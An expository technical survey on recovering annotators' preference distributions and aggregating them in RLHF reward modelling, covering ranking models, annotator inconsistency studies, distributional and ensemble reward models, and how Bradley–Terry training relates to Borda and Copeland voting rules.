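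For four responses, two comparisons per annotator are no longer enough to recover the distribution without further assumptions. The distribution has 23 independent numbers, but such data contain at most 21, from 6 pairwise shares and 15 ways to combine two different comparisons. Three comparisons are enough, because the share who rank the responses a b c d is the share who prefer a to b, b to c and c to d. In general, a developer can recover the distribution over rankings of m responses by asking each person to make m − 1 comparisons, if enough people answer each possible chain of questions. Nine responses require only eight comparisons per person but 362,880 chains, so the number of possible rankings is as much of an obstacle as it is with full rankings.

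### Choosing the best of three

A developer can also get the first-place shares by showing annotators all three responses and asking which is best. These answers and the pairwise comparisons together determine the distribution by the same formula. Different random samples of annotators can answer the two kinds of question, so nobody has to answer more than one question and the developer doesn't need annotator identifiers.

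*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to longer lists of responses. It assumes that a randomly drawn annotator's scores for the responses follow a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions. Each response has an average score, and each pair has a covariance, which measures how far liking one response goes with liking the other. If all the averages are equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the covariances are, so pairwise comparisons give no information about the covariances. The paper proves that in other cases too, infinitely many sets of averages and covariances fit the same pairwise shares. Best-of-three choices determine both, apart from changes that would not affect anybody's choice. The paper also shows that, for n responses, a number of triples that grows roughly with n² is enough for an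 estimate, although the total number of triples grows with n³.

This result depends on the assumption of a normal distribution, as the two populations that ranked concise and detailed answers show. Both populations choose a or b whenever either is on the list, and split evenly when the list contains only c and d. They therefore give the same answers to every question of the form "which of these is best?", whether the list has two, three or four responses. For four responses, such questions supply only 17 of the 23 independent numbers needed to specify the distribution over rankings. Comparing a with b and c with d in the same session distinguishes the populations, because everyone who picks a also picks c in the first population, while nobody who picks a also picks c in the second.

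Best-of questions make it easier to test whether the answers come from rankings. Doignon and Saito describe a 1978 theorem by Falmagne that gives the exact conditions for this when the developer knows the choices from every possible subset of the candidates. More detailed choice data can therefore settle whether any population of rankings fits the answers, though it may not identify which one.

### Recovering a distribution of tastes

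Linear social choice models each voter as having a weight for every feature of a response. The developer doesn't know how these weights are distributed across voters, and Ge and colleagues study how much of this distribution the developer can learn from a few comparisons per voter.

They prove that one comparison per voter is enough to find the direction of the average voter's weights. If the developer picks comparisons at random, so that the differences between responses point equally in all directions, the average difference in favour of the preferred response points in that direction. This is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but not to tell how much voters disagree. Suppose half the voters in one population like humour and half dislike it equally, with weights of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for humour and detail. In a second population, voters disagree about detail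 instead, with weights of (0, 1) and (0, −1). Any single comparison on which the voters have a preference splits 50–50 in both populations. As in Profiles 1 and 2, this happens because voters with opposite weights have opposite rankings.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per voter reveal the whole distribution of weights. In the example, both comparisons could offer a response with much more humour than the alternative, with slightly more detail in the first comparison and slightly less in the second. Voters who disagree about humour will choose the more humorous response both times or neither time, while voters who disagree about detail will choose it exactly once. A single question can also be enough if it asks whether the voter *strongly* prefers one response, for almost any fixed threshold of what counts as strong.

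Two comparisons work here for any number of responses, unlike in the case without features, because linear weights rule out most distributions over rankings. The theorem also requires that developers can find responses that differ in any chosen combination of features and can keep drawing new voters from the population. It gives every voter's weights the same overall length, which assumes that all voters care equally about responses overall. The question about strong preferences requires more control, since the developer must choose the size of the difference between responses as well as its direction. Developers may not have this much control over real prompts and responses. They can ask a language model for a shorter or funnier response, but it's much harder to change one of the model's thousands of internal features while leaving the others fixed.

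### Asking the same question twice

So far we have assumed that each annotator has a definite preference on every pair. If annotators are sometimes undecided, even an exact pairwise share has several possible meanings. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that all split 50–50 when they have to choose. In the first, everybody has a slight, changeable view and might answer either way. In the second, half always choose the first response and half always choose the second. In the third, nobody has a preference and everyone picks at random because the interface has no tie button. A developer might reasonably average the answers in the first population, offer different responses in the second, and collect better information in the third, but anonymous forced choices can't show which of these is appropriate.

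Asking the same annotator the same question twice helps separate a lasting split from indecision. In the earlier 60–40 split over the secular reply, two different annotators disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%, whether they all hold firm views or are all undecided. But when the same person answers twice, firm supporters and opponents never contradict themselves, while undecided people do so 48% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between the rate of disagreement across annotators and the rate of self-contradiction measures exactly how much of the conflict is persistent. They suggest collecting single answers for most of the dataset and repeating questions on a smaller part of it, which seems a sensible use of a limited budget. A tie button separately shows how many people have no preference.

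Repeats are also necessary to find the response or system with the highest average utility when people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and differ in taste. Suppose 60% of users value system a 0.2 points more than system b on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other 40% value it 0.4 points less. If the model multiplies these differences by 10, the first group chooses system a 88% of the time and the second only 2% of the time. System a then wins 54% of single comparisons, although its average utility is 0.04 lower. The logistic function flattens out at large differences, so the greater strength of the second group's preference has little effect on the win rate. Ge and colleagues' result about average utility doesn't apply here, because it relies on linear weights and a free choice of comparisons.

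*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) calculates how many times each user must repeat a comparison on the same task. The number depends on Δ, the smallest gap in average utility between any two systems. A simple method estimates each user's preference, caps the estimate at the largest possible value and averages the results. The cap biases the estimates, so the number of repeats this method needs grows with 1/Δ². Better methods need only a multiple of log(1/Δ) repeats, which is the best any method can do in the worst case. With these methods, halving the gap adds a fixed number of repeats instead of quadrupling the number.

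One of their methods corrects the bias by changing how the log-odds are estimated. If a user picks system a in W of d repeats, the usual estimate is log(W/(d − W)), which is infinite if all the answers agree. Aiyer and Shao replace it with H_W − H_{d−W}, where H_k is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H₀ is zero. The bias of this estimate shrinks exponentially as d grows. For the first group in the example, the true log-odds are 2, and the estimate averages 1.37 with three repeats and 1.87 with ten. Another of their methods varies the number of repeats at random. Users then need only a fixed number on average, however small the gap is, though a few have to answer many more.

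Existing data fall well short of this. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare the responses of two language models. It had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes per user across all tasks. Their theory also assumes that a user's repeated answers are independent. People who remember their first answer may simply repeat it, which would make an undecided user look like a firm supporter. Waiting a few days or mixing the repeats with other questions would reduce this problem, but would also make it harder to get the same person to answer again.

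## Fitting a statistical model of rankings

Few developers can ask each annotator enough questions to recover the distribution over rankings directly. Developers usually assume instead that the distribution follows a formula with a few adjustable numbers, and estimate those numbers from the data they have. For nine responses, the full distribution has 362,879 adjustable numbers, while the formula that matches most reward models has eight. Such a formula cannot represent most distributions, possibly including the annotators' true one.

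### Plackett–Luce and Mallows

The **Plackett–Luce model** gives each response a positive weight w and builds a ranking from the top. The chance that a response takes first place is its weight divided by the total weight. That response then leaves the list, and the same rule fills second place from those that remain. For three responses,

P(a b c) = w_a/(w_a + w_b + w_c) × w_b/(w_b + w_c).

If responses a, b and c have weights 3, 2 and 1, a comes first with probability 3/6 and b then comes second with probability 2/3, so the ranking a b c has probability 1/3. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the probabilities, so m − 1 numbers are enough to specify the model for m responses.

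The **Mallows model** starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings rarer the more they differ from it. If a ranking puts d pairs in the opposite order from the centre, its probability is

P(ranking) = φᵈ/Z,

where φ lies between 0 and 1, and Z is the sum of φᵈ over all rankings. With centre a b c and φ = 0.5, each reversed pair halves the probability, and Z is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 2.625.

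| Ranking | Plackett–Luce, weights 3, 2, 1 | Pairs reversed from a b c | Mallows, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b c | 1/3 = 0.333 | 0 | 0.381 |
| a c b | 1/6 = 0.167 | 1 | 0.190 |
| b a c | 1/4 = 0.250 | 1 | 0.190 |
| b c a | 1/12 = 0.083 | 2 | 0.095 |
| c a b | 1/10 = 0.100 | 2 | 0.095 |
| c b a | 1/15 = 0.067 | 3 | 0.048 |

In the Plackett–Luce column, the probabilities of the rankings with a above b add up to 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/10 = 3/5, which is w_a/(w_a + w_b). The same formula holds for every pair, whatever else is on the list. If we write each weight as e^r, this fraction becomes σ(r_a − r_b), so the Bradley–Terry model is the pairwise case of Plackett–Luce. The scores from a trained reward model therefore imply a complete distribution over rankings, even if no annotator ranked more than two responses.

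Setting φ = 1, or making all the Plackett–Luce weights equal, gives every ranking the same probability. Voting theorists call this uniform distribution **impartial culture** and use it as a benchmark, mostly for how often paradoxes occur. With three candidates and many voters, it produces a Condorcet cycle about 9% of the time. Nobody thinks it describes real voters, because it implies that a candidate's qualities don't affect its support. Under impartial culture, any two annotators would agree on half of all comparisons, but OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors agreed on 72.6%. The chance of 80 or more of 100 annotators preferring b to c, as in Profile 1, would be less than one in a billion.

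### Random scores and mixtures

Plackett–Luce is one of the **random utility models**, in which an annotator's score for a response y is r(y) + ε(y), where r(y) is the same for everyone and ε(y) is random. The annotator ranks the responses by their total scores. The distribution of ε determines how the difference in r between two responses affects the chance of preferring one to the other. Halpern and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that Bradley–Terry corresponds to noise with a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Independent Gumbel noise on each response gives Plackett–Luce for whole rankings. Normal noise gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, in which the chance of preferring a to b is Φ((r_a − r_b)/√2) if each response's noise has a variance of 1. Φ(t) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of t.

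If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every response, the response with the higher r always wins the majority, so these models can't produce a Condorcet cycle. Mallows can't either, since majorities follow the central ranking. A **mixture model** removes this restriction by dividing the population into K groups, each with its own distribution P_k and population share λ_k:

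P(ranking) = λ₁P₁(ranking) + … + λ_K P_K(ranking).

Three equal groups centred on the rankings a b c, b c a and c a b produce a cycle. A mixture of two Plackett–Luce groups over nine responses has 17 free parameters, eight for each group and one for the groups' shares. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, but pairwise shares alone determine neither the groups nor the distribution.

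### Checking the fit on Profile 1

Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that an annotator prefers a to b are w_a/w_b, so the odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. In Profile 1, the odds of a over b are 55/45 = 1.22 and the odds of b over c are 80/20 = 4. Their product is 4.89, which corresponds to a predicted share of 83% for a over c, but the actual share is 55%.

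Chance is unlikely to explain the mismatch. If separate samples of 100 annotators had judged each pair, the mismatch in the log-odds would be about 3.7 standard errors. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, which assumes a different noise distribution, also predicts 83%. No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three shares, and the best-fitting scores imply 45% for a over b, 65% for a over c and 70% for b over c. These scores rank b above a, even though most annotators prefer a to b.

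The models fit the complete rankings badly too. The next table shows the best-fitting Plackett–Luce and Mallows distributions and a mixture of two Mallows groups with hand-picked parameters. In the mixture, 55% of annotators belong to a group centred on a b c and 45% to one centred on b c a, with φ = 0.2 in both.

| Ranking | Profile 1 | Plackett–Luce | Mallows | Two Mallows groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
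| a b c | 45% | 21% | 30% | 38% |
| a c b | 10% | 10% | 19% | 8% |
| b a c | 0% | 27% | 19% | 13% |
| b c a | 35% | 20% | 12% | 32% |
| c a b | 0% | 9% | 12% | 3% |
| c b a | 10% | 14% | 8% | 6% |

Plackett–Luce gives its largest share to b a c, a ranking that none of the 100 annotators holds. Every annotator puts a first or last, but a model with one score per response can only give such a response a middling score. The mixture fits much better because it can score a high for one group and low for the other. With three responses, a mixture saves few numbers, if any, compared with the full distribution, but it saves more with longer lists.

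### One correct ranking or many

A fitted distribution can describe voters' mistakes or their preferences. Condorcet was modelling mistakes, and assumed that a correct ranking exists and that each voter orders any pair correctly with the same probability p, above one half. If we keep only the voters whose answers form a ranking, this gives the Mallows model with φ = (1 − p)/p, so φ = 0.5 corresponds to p = 2/3. In 1988 Peyton Young showed that, under Condorcet's assumptions, the ranking of three or more candidates most likely to be correct is the one that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes. In Profile 1 this is a b c, which contradicts 110 of the 300 pairwise votes, while b a c contradicts 120.

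In 2005, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm asked which voting rules are maximum likelihood estimators, meaning that they pick the most probable correct answer under some model of independent errors. Borda and plurality are. A rule is not if it can return the same result for two separate groups of voters but a different result when the groups vote together, because an answer that is the most probable given each group's votes must also be the most probable given the combined votes. This rules out Copeland's rule, which counts the pairwise majorities that each candidate wins.

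On the other reading, the distribution describes what people want. The 0.381 in the Mallows table then means that 38% of the population holds the ranking a b c and the other 62% prefer a different ranking. With more annotators, we would only measure this real disagreement more precisely. Under Condorcet's reading, the 62% are wrong, and with enough annotators we could identify the correct ranking and ignore theirs. The formula and the quality of fit are the same on both readings, so evidence for one over the other has to come from how the annotators behave.

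Comparing repeated labels from one annotator with labels from many annotators on the same item helps show whether disagreement is random error. If all disagreement were random error, people would contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. Saravanan and colleagues used simulated data to test whether a developer could distinguish changeable views, a lasting split and no preference. With 512 single labels per question, adding either up to 64 repeated labels or up to 64 labels from an interface with an abstain option still left two of the three cases indistinguishable. Adding both identified all three. The simulation followed the assumptions of their theory, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how common each case is among real annotators.

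### The same annotator twice

Repeated preference labels are rare, and the available ones are quite unstable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. If we ignore ties, someone who picked their usual favourite 80% of the time would repeat their choice at this rate. With 75 comparisons, the true repeat rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Each participant judged answers based on their own questions and personal details, so the study can't show how often two people would disagree about the same pair.

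Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for accidental repeats in existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one annotator had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They then took the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were exactly the same, and sorted them by probable cause:

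- They put 57% down to *non-attitudes*, where the content gave the person nothing to have a preference about. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
- They classed 32% as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. An annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one could see as balanced or as evasive.
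- The remaining five cases were four apparent misreadings and one real but unsettled opinion.

These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't imply that 57% of all ratings are meaningless. Ratings can also change when the underlying ranking doesn't. PRISM participants saw up to four answers at a time, and the same greeting may deserve a higher slider rating beside three bad answers than beside three good ones.

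Ghafouri and colleagues found similar instability in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are. On pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another. The less consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Random errors that cancel out wouldn't cause these differences. But part of the effect may be mechanical, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

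The stability of annotators' judgments depends heavily on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Every second rating was within one point of the first. This shows that annotators can be consistent when a question has a fairly clear answer, although similarity is easier to judge than preference, and a five-point scale leaves less room for ratings to change than a 100-point slider.

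Asking people to explain their choices may not reveal which ones are firm. People tend not to notice when someone swaps their stated choice for another, which is called *choice blindness*. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators also miss such swaps in preference data. Someone who accepts the opposite of their own answer probably didn't hold a strong view, or didn't remember it.

### Many annotators on one item

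Studies with several annotators per item provide evidence of real disagreement. The largest, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), uses the individual labels behind MultiPref, which has four per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five for each of about 12,000 pairs. It counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless they all reported a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

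To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of cause, several of which could apply to the same pair. Three of the researchers then independently labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
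| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotators' mistakes. Expertise doesn't seem to eliminate disagreement, since *Whose Gold?* reports that the two experts who judged each MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. The hand-coded causes are weaker evidence than they look, because the coders could see that one response was longer but not whether the annotator had cared about length. Even if all four annotators had clicked at random, a disagreement over two responses of different lengths would look like a disagreement about length.

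It would be better to measure both kinds of disagreement on the same pairs, which none of these preference studies did. Comparing across studies is risky, but the rough figures cast doubt on treating every split vote as a clash of values. Annotators agreed with themselves 68% of the time in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, slightly less than the 71% to 73% agreement between different people in the InstructGPT project and the 2026 study of research reports. The pairs in the memory study were chosen because they differed in their use of personal details, and they may have been unusually hard to judge.

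Even a stable disagreement may not be about values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who read "helpful" as informative, supportive or actionable. Each would give the same answers again, so the disagreement would appear lasting in a repeat test, but clearer instructions might remove it. Developers can look for this by interviewing annotators or by testing whether groups respond differently to particular questions. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) uses a statistical model that filters out noisy labels while preserving systematic differences between annotators from different backgrounds. On synthetic data, it recovered the true labels better than traditional aggregation methods. The model requires data on those backgrounds, which many datasets don't record.

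### A range of scores for each response

A developer who believes that much of the disagreement is real needs a reward model that can represent it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, made an early attempt. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model never sees, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions. Their reward model returns a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the loss for a comparison in which the annotator preferred a to b is

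−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(σ_a² + σ_b²)).

A wide spread moves the predicted share closer to 50% without changing the means. The other version, the categorical model, estimates a separate probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

The researchers tested both on a dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but the reward model's training data didn't indicate which criterion applied. The researchers measured r², the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' averages, with the rest due to hidden context. For the normal version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The lower combined value reflects the conflict between the two sets of instructions.

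They also used the spread to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of such prompts. The categorical model did worse, at 32.1%, when the researchers compared responses by their average scores. When they judged each response by its score at the bottom 1% of its distribution, the figure fell to 13.4%. This method picked the more helpful response to harmless prompts 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from penalising contested responses, which would also penalise an answer that a minority badly needs and the majority dislikes.

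The choice between the two versions matters for Profile 1, because no model with normally distributed scores can fit it. Let s_ab be the standard deviation of the difference between the scores of a and b. In Profile 1, a beats both b and c by 55 to 45, so its average lead would be 0.126 × s_ab over b and 0.126 × s_ac over c. The average lead of b over c would then be 0.126 × (s_ac − s_ab). These standard deviations obey the triangle inequality, as distances do, so this lead is at most 0.126 × s_bc. That means b could beat c by at most 55 to 45, but it actually wins by 80 to 20. The argument holds even if the scores are correlated.

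The categorical model can fit all three shares exactly. It does so if a has the highest score with probability 55% and the lowest with 45%, b has the middle score, and c is just below b with probability 80% and just above it with 20%. If the scores are independent, the four rankings in Profile 1 get 44%, 11%, 36% and 9%, very close to the true 45%, 10%, 35% and 10%. The close match is partly luck, because the model would return the same distribution for Profile 2, which has the same pairwise shares.

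Zhang and colleagues later improved the normal version by training on every annotator's label, including ties and the strength of each preference. They measured how well it detected pairs on which annotators significantly disagreed, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. On MultiPref, it scored 0.615, compared with 0.458 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels, and it predicted individual preferences as well as that model did. A version that predicts the distribution of annotators' 1-to-5 ratings scored 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Both versions do clearly better than guessing, but a developer who used them to find contested pairs would still make many mistakes.

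### Several reward models in proportion to the votes

A distribution of scores for each response doesn't show which preferences belong together. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead train several reward models, each with its own consistent ranking. This gives a mixture in which each group has a single ranking. Each model has a weight, and the predicted share of annotators who prefer a to b is the total weight of the models that score a above b. An ensemble is **ε-pairwise calibrated** if the squared difference between predicted and actual shares averages at most ε over prompts and pairs of responses.

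Profile 1 shows that a few reward models can be enough to match the pairwise preference shares. A single model with the ranking a b c predicts a 100% share for each pairwise majority, so its average squared error is (0.45² + 0.45² + 0.20²)/3 = 0.148. With 55% of the weight on a b c and 45% on b c a, only the share preferring b to c is wrong, and the error falls to 0.013. Three models with the rankings a b c, b c a and c b a and weights of 55%, 25% and 20% match every pairwise share, but they don't match the true distribution because they leave out the 10 annotators who rank a c b.

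The researchers prove that some ensemble with a number of models proportional to 1/ε always achieves an error of ε, however many annotators or responses there are. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for one prompt with known shares, because such a method could also determine whether a given set of shares lies in the linear ordering polytope.

In practice, they build the ensemble one model at a time:

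1. Train the first reward model to predict the fraction of annotators who preferred each response, rather than the majority's choice.
2. Subtract the ensemble's predicted shares from the observed fractions to get the remaining errors.
3. Train a new reward model to predict those errors, then add it to the ensemble.
4. Readjust all the weights to minimise the squared error, and repeat from step 2.

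They trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. Three datasets had human labels, with an average of 3.5 to 7.6 annotators per pair, and the fourth used scores from other models. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than any single model could achieve by always predicting the majority's choice, and the gains levelled off at around six models. The models in an ensemble also ranked new responses differently.

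That comparison favors the ensemble because the single model has to predict 0% or 100% for every pair, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict a 60% share. The restriction makes sense if the developer will train a language model to pursue one reward, since only the order of the scores then matters. But the comparison doesn't show that ensembles predict annotators' votes better than an ordinary reward model does. Small samples of annotators also limit how precisely the error can be measured. With four annotators and a true share of 60%, chance alone adds an average of 0.06 to the squared error.

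A developer could train one language model for each reward in a calibrated ensemble, then show users a range of answers, let them choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights. All three options treat split votes as evidence that annotators have different preferences. If annotators split 60–40 because each of them was undecided, the ensemble would still give 40% of its weight to rewards that favour the second response, even though no group of annotators prefers it.

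## Applying an aggregation rule to the distribution

A developer still needs a rule to turn the annotators' preferences into one result, however well a model fits those preferences. Rules differ in how much of the distribution they use, so the dataset limits which rules a developer can run.

### Rules sorted by the information they use

In 1977, Peter Fishburn sorted voting rules by the information they need. Some use only the direction of each majority. Copeland's rule, for example, ranks responses by the number of pairwise majorities they win, so a 51–49 win counts as much as a 99–1 win. Borda and maximal lotteries also use the size of each majority, so they need the pairwise shares. Other rules need information that pairwise shares don't contain. Plurality needs the share of annotators who rank each response first, and so does **random dictatorship**, which picks one annotator at random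 and returns that person's favourite response.

| Rule | What it uses | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Direction of each majority | a | a |
| Borda | Pairwise shares | b | b |
| Maximal lotteries | Pairwise shares | a, always | a, always |
| Plurality | Full rankings | a | b |
| Random dictatorship | Full rankings | a 55%, b 35%, c 10% | a 35%, b 45%, c 20% |

Profile 2 has the same pairwise shares as Profile 1, so the first three rules must give the same result for both. A rule that uses full rankings may still pick the same winner in both. Instant-runoff voting elects candidate a in both profiles, since a has 55 first places in Profile 1 and reaches 55 in Profile 2 once the 20 votes for c move to a. But a developer who has only pairwise shares can't run plurality or random dictatorship.

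Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, and note the criticism that it can reward blandness. Profile 1 fits that description, with a as the polarising response and b as the acceptable one. In Profile 2, however, 40 annotators rank response a second and only 25 rank it last, and its Borda score is still 1.10. Borda gives the same score to a response that divides people and one that many find tolerable if their pairwise shares are the same.

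### Why Bradley–Terry training follows Borda

Standard reward-model training also uses only pairwise shares, and under some conditions it ranks responses exactly as Borda does. Three conditions are sufficient:

- each response has its own score, which training can adjust without affecting any other score;
- training uses the true pairwise shares, with every pair of responses sampled equally often;
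- some finite set of scores minimises the loss.

The third condition holds if every response wins at least some of its comparisons against every other response, as in Profile 1.

Write P(y ≻ z) for the share who prefer y to z. Training then minimises

L(r) = −Σ P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. If we change r(y) slightly, each pair that includes y changes the loss at a rate of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z), which is the predicted share minus the actual one. At the minimum these differences must add up to zero, so

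Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y ≻ z) = Borda score of y,

with both sums over all z other than y. The model may get every individual share wrong, but its predicted shares for each response add up to that response's Borda score.

Let F(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, so that the same function applies to every response. At t = r(y), the sum includes y's own term, σ(0) = 1/2, so F(r(y)) equals y's Borda score plus 1/2. Since F always increases with t, the response with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward.

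With c's score fixed at 0, the best scores for Profile 1 are about 0.63 for a and 0.84 for b. These scores produce the poorly fitting shares we saw earlier, 65% for a over c and 45% for a over b, when the true shares are both 55%. The two fitted shares still add up to a's Borda score of 1.10. The last stage of RLHF can then greatly magnify b's lead. At β = 10, a language model that starts out giving a and b equally often ends up giving b about eight times as often as a.

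According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation for the minimum appears in a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results, and several researchers later found it independently. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF in 2023.

The reward order can change when some pairs are compared less often than others. Suppose the developer collects a–b and a–c comparisons equally often but collects few b–c comparisons. If b–c comparisons are less than a quarter as common as each of the others, a has a higher reward than b, because training gives little weight to b's large win over c. A fixed penalty on the squared scores doesn't change the order for a single prompt, because it adds a multiple of t to F(t) and the sum still increases with t.

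### Training on majority labels

Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems take a majority vote on each pair before training and discard the minority's labels as noise. Xiao and colleagues show that this step changes the aggregation rule from Borda to Copeland.

The proof is the same, except that each share P(y ≻ z) is now 1 if most annotators prefer y and 0 if most prefer z. The shares for y therefore add up to the number of majorities it wins, which is its Copeland score. In Profile 1, a wins two majorities, b wins one and c wins none, so the reward model ranks them a, b, c. This preprocessing step has changed the winner from b to a.

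Profile 1 no longer has a finite set of best scores, because its majority labels form a perfect ranking and the loss keeps falling as the gaps between the scores grow. Real training avoids this by stopping early or penalising large scores. With one majority label per pair and a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores, a leads b by 1.76 points, and b leads c by the same amount. Reducing the penalty to a tenth of that increases each lead to 3.39 points, and both penalties give the same order as Copeland's rule.

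The scores also exaggerate a's support. With a lead of 1.76, the model predicts that 85% of annotators prefer a to b, when only 55% do. The size of the lead depends on the penalty rather than the size of the majority, because a 55–45 majority and a 95–5 majority produce the same label. A model trained on majority labels can therefore rank the Condorcet winner first but greatly overestimate its support.

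### One label per comparison

Xiao and colleagues use this result to defend standard practice. Critics had pointed out that RLHF behaves like Borda and so can pass over a Condorcet winner, which made its practical success puzzling. They reply that each comparison usually has just one label, because hiring a second annotator for all of them would double the cost. Every recorded share is then 0 or 1, and ordinary training already follows Copeland's rule. They prove that a response that wins all its recorded comparisons gets the highest reward. If the recorded answers form a ranking, the rewards follow it. As with majority labels, the rewards in these cases are finite only if something limits their size.

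The theorem assumes that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses to a prompt. The annotator may differ from pair to pair, and one person's answers may form a cycle. The "majority" for each pair is therefore one annotator's choice, which may not match the majority in the population.

We can see how much this matters by drawing labels from Profile 1. Each of the three pairs could go to a different random annotator, or one random annotator could label all three.

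| Recorded labels | A different annotator for each pair | One annotator for all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| a wins both its comparisons | 30% | 55% |
| b wins both its comparisons | 36% | 35% |
| c wins both its comparisons | 9% | 10% |
| The labels form a cycle | 25% | 0% |

When a different annotator labels each pair, b wins more often than a, even though a is the Condorcet winner among the 100 annotators. Training fits the recorded labels, but they are a very small sample. When one annotator labels every pair, that person's favourite wins, so the procedure is random dictatorship. InstructGPT is closer to this case, because OpenAI's contractors each ranked several responses to a prompt.

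Real reward models also pool information across prompts. Suppose a developer has thousands of prompts like this one, each with three labels from different annotators, and the reward model can't distinguish between the prompts. The pooled labels have shares of 55%, 55% and 80%, so training again produces the Borda ranking, with b first. The defence is therefore much less convincing for a model that generalises across prompts than for one that could learn separate scores for each prompt.

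Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental" because it comes from limits on cost, and they recommend majority labels when developers can afford several annotators per pair. They also show that the one-label assumption doesn't guarantee unanimity. If the only labels are a over b, b over c and c over a, all three responses get equal rewards, even though every recorded comparison of a with b favours a.

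### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A cycle is a problem for any method that gives each response a score. In the Condorcet cycle, where a third of the annotators hold each of the rankings a b c, b c a and c a b, all three responses have the same Borda and Copeland scores. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that chance variation in training would then push one reward slightly above the others. At β = 10, an accidental lead of 0.1 would raise that response's probability from 33% to 58%, although the annotators' rankings don't favour it overall.

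Maximal lotteries avoid this by choosing probabilities instead of a single winner. Define the margin of y over z as

M(y, z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y).

A lottery p is **maximal** if its average margin against every other lottery is zero or more. Checking p against each single response is enough, because every lottery is a weighted average of single responses.

In the Condorcet cycle, each majority has a margin of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The average margin of a lottery with probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c is

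- (p_c − p_b)/3 against a;
- (p_a − p_c)/3 against b;
- (p_b − p_a)/3 against c.

None of these can be negative, so p_c must be at least p_b, p_a at least p_c, and p_b at least p_a. All three must therefore equal one third. Rock, paper, scissors has the same solution. In general, a maximal lottery is the best strategy in a game where two players each choose a response and score its margin over the other's. John von Neumann proved that such a strategy always exists, and linear programming can find it.

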